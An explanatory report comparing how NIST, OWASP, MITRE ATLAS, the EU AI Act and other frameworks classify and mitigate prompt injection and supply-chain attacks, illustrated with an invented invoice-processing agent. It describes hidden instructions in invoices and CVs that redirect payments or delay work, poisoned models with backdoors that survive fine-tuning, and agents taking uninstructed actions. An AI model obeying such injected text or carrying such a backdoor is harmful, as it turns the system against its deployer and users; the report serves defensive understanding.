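# Prompt Injection and Supply-Chain Attacks in AI Risk Frameworks: Classification, Recommended Mitigations and Test Results

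## What a deployed AI system reads and what it is built from

Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks are two ways of turning an AI system against the people who run it or rely on it. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model, a program that generates text, follow instructions that its user or its deployer (the organisation that runs the system) did not intend. A supply-chain attack arrives through a component or dataset that the deployer obtained from someone else. Both resemble older attacks on ordinary software, but language-model applications are unusually vulnerable to them because much of the text they process and many of their components come from outside the deployer.

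The example from here on is an invented company that makes kitchen equipment and uses an AI assistant in its accounts department. Suppliers email their invoices. The assistant reads the emails and attachments, looks up the matching purchase order and supplier record, and prepares a payment. It runs on an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. It accesses the accounting system through a connector written by an independent developer. A connector is software that links a model to an outside tool or data source.

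### How the input comes together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Each time the assistant handles an invoice, the application around the model assembles that sequence from several sources.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions in ordinary language, such as to match each invoice to a purchase order, draft a payment and flag any mismatch. The user message follows, perhaps a clerk's request to process the morning's invoices. The application then uses retrieval, which means fetching documents at run time and adding them to the input. It searches for documents relevant to the request, so different requests bring in different documents. Here it might fetch the supplier's contract and the last few emails. Some applications also keep a memory, which is a set of notes saved from earlier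 sessions and added to later inputs, such as the fact that one supplier always bills in euros.

The assistant receives tool results while it works. It is an agent, a system that calls a model repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose actions through tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as a supplier's number for a record lookup. The application runs the lookup, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. By the time the payment is ready, the input may contain a dozen passages by half a dozen authors, of whom only the developer and the clerk are entitled to give instructions.

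Applications usually assemble the prompt from a template, a fixed text with gaps to fill. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes application frameworks whose templates mix the developer's trusted text with values that come from elsewhere at run time. The result is one flat stream in which only text marks the boundary between instructions and data.

Developers fine-tune chat models (train them further after the main training) on conversations in which special markers separate and label each speaker's turn. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that software converts a list of messages, each with its role, into a single token sequence that includes these markers. But the markers are tokens like all the others. They affect the model's output only because it was trained on them, and nothing in the mechanism blocks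 a command that appears under the wrong label.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

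Prompt injection exploits the same kind of flaw as SQL injection, which programmers dealt with through parameterized queries. These queries fix the structure of a command before any outside text goes in, so the database can treat that text only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same repair is not available for prompt injection because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from values, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Citing earlier measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably separated the two, the paper concludes that the boundary has to be outside the model.

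*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that delimiters, role labels and written warnings create no hard security boundary, but it lists training models to respect labels such as "untrusted document" and "tool output" as an open research direction. Even if such training eventually works, a company cannot count on today's models to ignore an instruction inside an invoice just because the application has labelled the invoice as data.

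*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation of why the labels fail. It measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that injected text occupies the same region of that representation as the trusted role it imitates. A command in a web page can work because it sounds like a user, whatever its label. In one set of tests, text that resembled the model's own reasoning raised the attack success rate against frontier models from near zero to 60%. This rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the tester's stated goal. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, also predicted which attacks would succeed. An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as the model, and a defence that stops one known attack may fail against the next, so tests are more informative when they use an adaptive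 attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

### Where injected text gets in

An AI assistant in an accounts department reads invoices, which anyone can send. Suppose one contains a sentence telling the assistant to pay into a different account. The application copies the whole invoice into the model's input, a few hundred tokens below the developer's instructions. If the model follows that sentence, the assistant prepares a payment to the wrong recipient.

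*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a similar example from recruitment. An employer has a model summarise a CV that contains a line telling the model to call the applicant the best candidate. Such a line can be invisible to human readers, so the clerk in the invoice example might open the same invoice and see nothing odd.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places an instruction in content that the system reads. In direct prompt injection, the system's own user types the instruction, as when a clerk in a hurry tells the assistant to disregard its rule about purchase orders. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output. An accounts department has less reason to worry about jailbreaks than a public chatbot's operator does, since its clerks have little to gain from forbidden text. It has more reason to worry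 about instructions placed in suppliers' emails.

### What the application consists of

The company did not make most of its assistant. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application on top. The usual division looks like this:

| Part | Who usually supplies it | In the invoice assistant |
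|---|---|---|
| Model | A model developer, as a download or through a hosted service; sometimes a third party that has fine-tuned someone else's model | An open-weight model from a public sharing site |
| Training data | Authors of web pages all over the internet, by way of the model developer or a dataset publisher | Out of the company's sight |
| Fine-tuning data | Human contributors whom the model developer recruits; the deployer itself | Two years of the company's own invoices |
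| Software packages | Open-source maintainers and software vendors | The library that fills the templates and runs the tools |
| Connectors | The maker of the tool, or independent developers | The link to the accounting system |
| Hosted services | Cloud and software companies | Email, storage and the rented servers that run the model |

Training data is the hardest of these to inspect. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, more than any staff could read. Some dataset publishers supply only a list of web addresses, so whoever owns an address on the day of the download determines what the developer gets. The volume of data and the number of people who control it create opportunities for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves.

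The risks from the model itself depend a good deal on how its developer releases it. A company that rents access to a hosted model relies on the provider to look after it. A company that downloads the weights can modify its own copy, but anyone else can also download them, alter them and offer the altered version for download. Model poisoning means supplying or altering a model so that it carries harmful behaviour. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, so ordinary use does not reveal it. The company's own fine-tuning on its invoices may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

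According to Hugging Face, chat models come with their own chat templates, and the formats differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. So when the company downloads a model, it also gets from its supplier the code that marks which words are the clerk's and which are someone else's.

The connector is the clearest place for a bad component to get into the assistant. It needs credentials for the accounting system to look up records and draft payments. If its developer, or an intruder in the developer's account, publishes a harmful update and the company installs it, the new code runs with those credentials. The code can copy out supplier records or change an account number in them without manipulating any model. It can also insert text that manipulates the model, because whatever the connector returns goes into the input as a tool result. A component from the supply chain can therefore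 be a source of injected text, which checking the inbox alone would miss.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they can control. In the accounts department, the clerks have query access, meaning they can type to the model. Suppliers have resource control, because they can change their own invoices, which the system will read. Anyone whose pages ended up in the training set has training data control, and anyone who could change the weights before the company downloaded them has model control. The connector that steals records fits less easily, because these categories describe control over a model's inputs, data or parameters. Stealing records with a stolen credential is ordinary computer crime, and the company would need a different sort of document for guidance on it.

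### Six kinds of document

People loosely call most publications on these risks "frameworks", but the publications differ in what a company can do with them. Here, a mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an attack.

- A risk management framework is a process that an organisation follows to find its risks, judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them.
- An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes, so that people in different organisations can use the same word for the same thing.
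- A ranked risk list gives the risks that its compilers consider most important, in order.
- A control catalogue is a collection of controls, and a control is a mitigation written precisely enough for an auditor to check.
- A binding law places duties on the organisations within its scope, with penalties for those that fail to meet them.
- A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own policy on testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and on the safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

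NIST alone publishes several of these. It released its risk management framework on 26 January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months. Its use is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage, and warns that the actions under them are not a checklist. A company that worked through them would have someone responsible for the invoice assistant and some idea of how it might fail, but would still have to choose its own defences.

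The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and describes mitigations. By its own terms it has no legal force, and it does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. The best-known ranked list is the Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and its first entry is prompt injection.

NIST has a general catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and is writing overlays for it, which are selections of controls for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The invoice assistant would come under single agents. One long-standing control is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. An auditor could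 check whether the assistant's credentials allow it to draft a payment but not to edit a supplier's bank details.

### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

The term "Super Intelligence" in that last title comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the order the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They need not change what they have already issued.

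The new term covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in the existing US statute, so the invoice assistant counts as super intelligence in the official usage. Writers on AI safety generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a reader who assumes that meaning will misunderstand a NIST page.

NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in some names but not others. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The overlay project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. The project on applying NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, but its draft is still titled *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. New publications use the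 new term, including a draft on "SI-driven uplift" that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A search for either term alone will miss some of the material.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, which could be wider than the present one. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* predicts mainly administrative effects in the near term, but warns that federal terms could later diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

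## Which frameworks name prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Most documents about attacks on AI systems name both prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. General frameworks do so less consistently. NIST's main risk framework and the EU's AI Act both name data poisoning, one form of supply-chain attack, but cover prompt injection only through broader wording. NIST's control overlays would give an auditor controls to check in the invoice assistant, but NIST has not yet published them for language models or agents.

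Five of the texts come from NIST. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the general framework, and the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies it to systems that produce text, images and other content. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues names and classifies the attacks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) extends NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI, and the overlays will adapt the controls in Special Publication 800-53.

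OWASP (2026) ranks the risks of language-model applications in a list dated 3 August 2026 and has had a separate list for agents since December 2025. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) dates from 2023. The UK government issued a code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, based a standard on it. Of these, only the EU's AI Act is binding law.

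"Named" here means the text uses the attack's name or describes the attack specifically. "General terms" means the wording is broad enough to include the attack without mentioning it.

| Document | Prompt injection | Supply-chain attacks | Date and status | Force | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | General terms | Data poisoning named; other third-party risks in general terms | January 2023; under revision | Voluntary | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI |
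| NIST, Generative AI Profile | Named | Named | July 2024; final | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use generative AI |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Named | Named | 2025; final | Voluntary | People who build, deploy, assess or govern AI |
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | Named | Named | December 2025; preliminary draft | Voluntary | Any organisation that uses or develops AI |
| NIST, SP 800-53 overlays | No overlay for language models yet | Provenance and authenticity controls, in an outline for predictive AI | January 2026 outline; no public draft on the project page of 20 October 2026 | Voluntary, unless a contract says otherwise | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 |
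| OWASP, list for language-model applications | Named, first place | Named, third place in the 2025 edition | August 2026 | Voluntary | Developers, architects, security teams |
| OWASP, list for agents | Named, as a way to hijack an agent's goal | Named, fourth place | December 2025 | Voluntary | Builders and defenders of agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Named | Named | Continually updated | Voluntary | Security teams |
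| Google SAIF | Named | Data poisoning named | June 2023 | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Named | Named | January and April 2025 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | General terms | Data and model poisoning named | 2024; start date for high-risk duties under review | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems |

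### NIST's general framework

The short security section of NIST's AI RMF lists three common concerns: adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property through system endpoints. It does not mention prompt injection, a term that was about four months old when the framework came out.

NIST's closest wording is in a passage on resilience, which it extends beyond the origin of data to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice is making adversarial use of the accounts department's model, but a manager would have to know about the attack already to recognize it in that wording.

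The framework has much more on third parties. NIST warns that a model's developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that deploys it, and may not disclose how it measured. It then sets out several outcomes that a company should reach:

- Policies address the risks of third-party software and data "and other supply chain issues", and contingency plans exist for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems (Govern 6).
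- The company maps the risks of every component, including third-party ones, and records its internal controls for them (Map 4).
- The company monitors third-party resources regularly, and includes pre-trained models in its routine maintenance (Manage 3).

The kitchen-equipment company could place each of its components somewhere in this scheme, with its downloaded model under Manage 3 and its accounting connector under Map 4. But the outcomes don't address deliberate attacks. Govern 6 and Map 4 both single out the infringement of third-party intellectual property, and the contingency plans concern "failures or incidents". A company could go a long way towards meeting these outcomes with a register of licences and a list of suppliers' support numbers, without ever checking whether anyone had tampered with the model's weights.

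Under Measure, a company evaluates the security and resilience of its system "as identified in the MAP function", so if it doesn't record prompt injection during mapping, nothing later in the process calls for a test of it. If the company decides that it cannot measure a risk, it need only document that.

NIST had promised a formal review of the framework by 2028, but a revision is already under way. Megas and colleagues attribute it to the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 policy. Version 1.0 remains the text to cite until a new one appears. In April 2026, NIST also began a further profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, with a concept note.

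The Generative AI Profile covers prompt injection, which the 2023 text of the AI RMF leaves out and which is the invoice assistant's most obvious weakness. It places both direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, alongside data poisoning, and treats the integration of third-party components as a separate risk category. It also suggests actions for the framework's outcomes, so a company that uses the AI RMF for a language-model application should read the two together.

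### The Cyber AI Profile

Many companies already organise their security work around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of 106 outcomes such as keeping an inventory of software. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues note what AI changes for three purposes: securing an organisation's own AI systems (Secure), using AI for cyber defence (Defend) and resisting attacks by people who use AI (Thwart). They propose a priority for each outcome under each purpose, from 1, the highest, to 3, which they call foundational and do not regard as low.

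The draft names prompt injection in the row on options for responding to risk, which recommends that organisations prepare specific responses to prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour). This advice is in the Defend column, with priority 3. In the Secure column of the same row, where the invoice assistant belongs, the entry is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". There is no obvious reason why a company should plan for prompt injection in its security team's chatbot but not in the system that drafts its payments. The placement looks like a drafting accident, and a final version may well move the advice. In any case, the Secure purpose includes protecting AI systems from adversarial inputs.

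Supply chains get ten rows of their own. For Secure, two of them have the highest priority: building supply-chain risk into the organisation's wider risk management, and watching each supplier for as long as the relationship lasts. Much of the advice is that existing methods still work but matter more, because AI systems depend on outsiders for data, computing power, models and software. The draft does add some new points:

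- An organisation should give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware.
- An AI software bill of materials, a list of the components in a system, can make suppliers more accountable.
- Before signing a contract, the buyer should make sure that the supplier's training methods and input data are accessible and transparent.
- Network monitoring should include traffic to model registries and dataset sources, to help detect attempted supply-chain attacks.

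The accounts department would struggle to meet the requirement about training data, because developers of open-weight models often publish the weights but little about the data. The company could ask the developer for details or choose a more open one, but a small buyer cannot make a large developer open its records.

Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The next step is the first formal public draft, and they warn that significant changes are possible. They also describe the draft's priorities as subjective, based on observation and expert opinion. The December text appears to be the latest available. A company can borrow from it but should not build an audit around its numbering, which may change.

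### The control overlays NIST has still to write

The SP 800-53 catalogue already contains controls for most computer systems. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people who write an overlay select controls from the catalogue, reword them where a technology needs it, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. The overlay project, now abbreviated to COSIS, will do this for AI.

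In an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies but does not generate text, NIST (2026) described a three-step method for selecting security controls. First, NIST finds the SP 800-53 controls that address each attack in the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. Second, it identifies the controls that an organisation should already have if it has implemented NIST's standard set for moderate-impact systems. Third, it tailors controls to the use case, including some from the standard set.

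The example entry for least privilege states whether the control belongs to the standard set, which stages of the system's life it applies to, and what it means for this kind of AI: the organisation works out the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need, and authorises only that. The template also has a field for the identifier of the relevant attack in Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue. An auditor could then trace a named attack to a measure that a company either has or lacks, a link the AI RMF does not provide.

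The outline's longer list of candidate controls includes several that bear on supply chains, such as the provenance of components and checks that they are authentic. One candidate control would restrict a system's inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That could work for the outline's first example, sensor readings from a company's own machines. It is harder to apply to the second, software that scans CVs and predicts which applicants will succeed, because the software is meant to accept CVs from strangers. Systems that process invoices have the same problem.

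NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline rescheduled the overview and the predictive overlay for April to June 2026, but the project page of 20 October 2026 lists neither and still describes all five use cases as proposed. The outline puts generative AI next, then developers, and finally a single volume for agents, working alone or in groups, which would cover the invoice assistant. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

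In the meantime, a company can use the general controls, since the overlays will use the same catalogue. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* can help it choose them. It combines NIST's standards with the threats in ATLAS, so that people selecting and assessing controls also consider poisoning, adversarial inputs and models of unclear origin.

### Incident guidance that leaves injected agents out

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.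 The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so the definition excludes them.

If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account because of a sentence hidden in an invoice, the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with the company's system as the target. If the assistant makes an unauthorised payment that no one prompted, the event would fit the new definition, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. The distinction makes sense for researchers studying agents that depart from their task on their own. It doesn't help the company at first, because someone has to check the logs for a hidden sentence before the company can tell which kind of incident it has.

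ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices are voluntary. They mainly concern developers of advanced agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its main handbook on incident response, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Related guidance would cover incidents in training data, models and the AI supply chain.

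### Lists and catalogues from outside government

OWASP and MITRE write about attacks, so both clearly name prompt injection and supply-chain risks. Supply chain ranked third in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications. Third place now goes to excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP (2026) says it adjusted the ranking based on real incidents as well as expert opinion.

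In the agent list, the first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goal, with prompt injection as one means, and the fourth is vulnerabilities in the agent's supply chain. ATLAS does not rank techniques but gives each one an identifier. It has separate identifiers for prompt injection, supply-chain compromise, poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models.

Anyone responsible for the invoice assistant would soon have to deal with several frameworks that use different terms. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's documents, ATLAS, the agent list and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a long-established catalogue of types of software flaws. A security team that already records ATLAS techniques can use the appendix to find the matching OWASP entries and read their advice. The team can also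 show a customer who asks about one framework which of its existing work is relevant.

Such mappings are most useful between documents of the same kind. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an independent project on a personal website, links supply-chain risks to four specific techniques in ATLAS and to numbered entries in both OWASP lists. For the AI RMF, it gives only "Govern", "Map", "Measure" and "Manage", which is the entire framework, and for ISO/IEC 42001 it gives only "controls". Mappings this broad show that the documents share a topic, but they are not evidence that the other framework names the risk, let alone that a company that follows one has satisfied the other.

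OWASP published a separate crosswalk to established security, risk and compliance frameworks on 1 September 2026. It has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns rules that software enforces while an agent is running. A ranked list can identify prompt injection as a risk, but it cannot enforce such rules, and the developer still has to decide what the assistant may do when an attack occurs.

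Google's SAIF names prompt injection and data poisoning as examples of the risks it addresses. Google also co-founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) covers data, infrastructure, models and applications. It emphasizes tracking provenance, so that a company can tell where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it.

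Some US government advice is narrower still. A May 2025 guide to AI data security, on the site of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), is for organisations that use AI systems in their operations. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. Prompt injection is not one of them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, goes further and writes controls. Its AI Controls Matrix of July 2025 has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and sorts them by threat, including an insecure supply chain. The matrix is for cloud providers and their customers, who can use it to ask each other who is responsible for what.

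### What an adopter takes on

A company that says it follows one of these documents may have promised very little. NIST lets organisations use "as many – or as few" suggestions from its overlays and from the AI RMF's companion playbook as they like. The AI RMF also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and its options for responding to a risk are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The accounts department could record prompt injection as a risk, accept the remaining risk because the assistant drafts only small payments and a person approves each one, and be following the framework correctly.

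A framework for banks and insurers, which came out of a partnership led by the US Treasury in February 2026, turns NIST's guidance into controls that an outsider can examine. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes how the framework keeps NIST's four functions but divides them into 230 controls, with examples of the evidence that would show each one in operation. NIST asks for policies on third-party risk, while the financial framework has institutions set up a process for evaluating and selecting third-party AI, with criteria on security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. An examiner could ask to see those criteria and recent decisions made under them. Institutions don't have to adopt the framework.

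Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. Independent bodies audit a company against the standard's requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and improvement, and its annex of controls includes some on suppliers. The certificate covers the management system, not how often a hidden instruction gets past the invoice assistant, so a customer who wants to know that has to ask for test results.

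Contracts can also make a voluntary text compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, already require contractors to implement SP 800-53. Some procurements also require SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on cybersecurity in supply chains. The article predicts that contracts will also come to require SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres. The overlays could plausibly become requirements too, because they build on SP 800-53, which contracts already cite.

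Courts and regulators may judge a company against a framework even if no contract requires the company to follow it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took reasonable care. This is a law firm's forecast about a preliminary draft. If it proves right, a company that ignored a named risk would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, which may be the main practical effect of putting prompt injection in a voluntary framework.

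Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, is responsible for compliance. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

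Article 15 does not use the term "prompt injection". Its general duty seems to cover the attack, since an instruction hidden in a document is a third party's attempt to alter a system's output. The phrase about inputs that make a model err perhaps covers it too, but that phrase came from research on classifiers, which attackers fool into assigning the wrong label. A provider could argue that a model that obeys an injected instruction has followed the text it was given and so has not made a mistake in the sense of the Act. That argument would be weak, given the breadth of the opening sentence, but harmonised standards that named the attack would settle the question.

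Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not apply to most companies' invoice assistants, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary bookkeeping. The list does include software that screens job applicants, so an employer's CV reader would come under Article 15, while the same model in the accounts department would not, even with access to money. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a provider has to check which date applies to its system.

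The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is for developers of the underlying models. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and mainly covers society-wide risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Choosing a model whose developer has signed does not fulfil a deployer's own responsibilities.

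The UK's voluntary code has 13 principles, including one on securing the supply chain. Its introduction gives indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as reasons why AI needs a separate code from ordinary software. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and has since made it a European Standard. Neither version is law, but a buyer can write the ETSI standard into a contract, which is easier than inventing requirements and works across borders.

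Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is also voluntary. It is written for organisations that deploy agents. It first covers limits on what an agent may do, such as which tools and data it can reach, then human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. It is the government text outside the US that is closest in subject to an assistant that drafts payments.

### Frontier safety frameworks

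Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are developers' policies for deciding when one of their own models has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The harms considered are large-scale deaths or very large economic damage, so a diverted payment to a supplier falls far below the threshold.

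This is why a deployer should not expect much help from these frameworks on either risk. Their safeguards against misuse concern people who try to extract dangerous help from a model, so jailbreaks are more relevant to them than instructions injected through an email. Their security measures mainly protect the model's weights from theft. A thief might get in through a compromised software package, so a supply-chain attack on the developer could matter a great deal, but it would threaten the developer's model rather than the customer's accounts.

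An agent with strong cyber abilities that obeys a stranger's instructions could do the kind of damage these policies exist to prevent, and the case for treating prompt injection as a frontier risk gets stronger as agents get more access. Developers revise the policies often, so a reader who needs the exact wording may need to check the current version. For the company choosing a model for its accounts department, a better source is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic, for example, has included results of prompt-injection tests in its system cards.

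## How the frameworks define prompt injection

NIST, OWASP and MITRE all describe prompt injection as input that makes a model do something unintended. They differ on whose intentions count, whether an attacker has to be involved, and whether jailbreaks belong in the same class. These differences matter when a company compares two developers' test results, because the developers may have counted different attacks as prompt injection.

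### The definitions side by side

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) defines prompt injection very broadly, as changing the input to a generative AI system so that it behaves in unintended ways. It covers both direct and indirect prompt injection, and describes an attacker carrying out each.

NIST defines prompt injection in section 2.9, on information security. It warns there that generative AI may make it easier to attack other people's computers, and that AI systems themselves give attackers more targets. NIST discusses prompt injection as part of this larger attack surface and notes that researchers have already used indirect injection to steal proprietary data. This placement makes the attack a matter for a company's security staff, who usually already have procedures for intrusions.

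Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks more precisely, by the attacker's goals as well as what the attacker can control, and give each class an identifier. Direct prompting attacks (NISTAML.018) need only query access, while indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) needs control of a resource that the system reads. In indirect injection, the user is often the victim, as when a clerk's assistant follows a hidden instruction in an invoice.

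In the body of the catalogue, NISTAML.018 covers every direct prompting attack, and "direct prompt injection" is only the subset in which the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In the index, the same number is labelled simply "Prompt Injection". A tester who cites the number could therefore mean an attack on a finished application or an attack on a bare model with no system prompt.

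OWASP lists prompt injection in language-model applications as LLM01:2026. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* paraphrases the definition as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That wording does not mention an attacker, and the 2025 edition explicitly allowed for accidents. In one of its examples, an employer puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it triggers it by asking a language model to improve a CV for the job.

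OWASP's agent list has its own entry, ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. It covers attackers who manipulate an agent's objectives, its choice of tasks or how it makes decisions. They can do this through prompts, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents or poisoned outside data. The entry is defined by the effect on the agent, so an injected line that only changed the tone of a summary would probably not count.

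Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains when each of OWASP's two lists applies. The general list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The agent list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the lists, and OWASP advises people to read both. The invoice assistant falls under the agent list because it can draft payments.

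MITRE's ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, with direct and indirect versions. An adversary writes malicious prompts that cause the model to act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. ATLAS describes the steps of an intrusion, so MITRE also explains how an adversary can use the injection as a foothold to issue privileged commands or get past other defences.

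| Text | What has to happen | Attacker needed? | Where a jailbreak belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Generative AI Profile | Someone changes the input, and the system behaves in unintended ways | Yes, in both forms that NIST describes | With dangerous and violent content, outside information security |
| Vassilev and colleagues | A user, or a third party who controls a resource, manipulates the system towards a harmful goal | Yes | Among direct prompting attacks |
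| OWASP, LLM01 | Input alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | No | Inside prompt injection, in the 2025 edition |
| OWASP, ASI01 | An attacker redirects an agent's objectives, tasks or decisions | Yes | Outside, unless it redirects an agent |
| MITRE ATLAS, AML.T0051 | An adversary's prompt makes the model act in unintended ways | Yes | In a separate technique, AML.T0054 |

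### What the attacker is after

Vassilev and colleagues list four goals for attacks on generative AI. Three are traditional concerns of computer security, and attackers can use indirect prompt injection to pursue any of those three.

An attack on availability stops other people from using the system properly. Researchers have demonstrated a hidden instruction that tells a model to finish a long task before it answers, and another that tells a chatbot it may not use its search tool. An invoice containing either instruction could delay a morning's payments without diverting any money.

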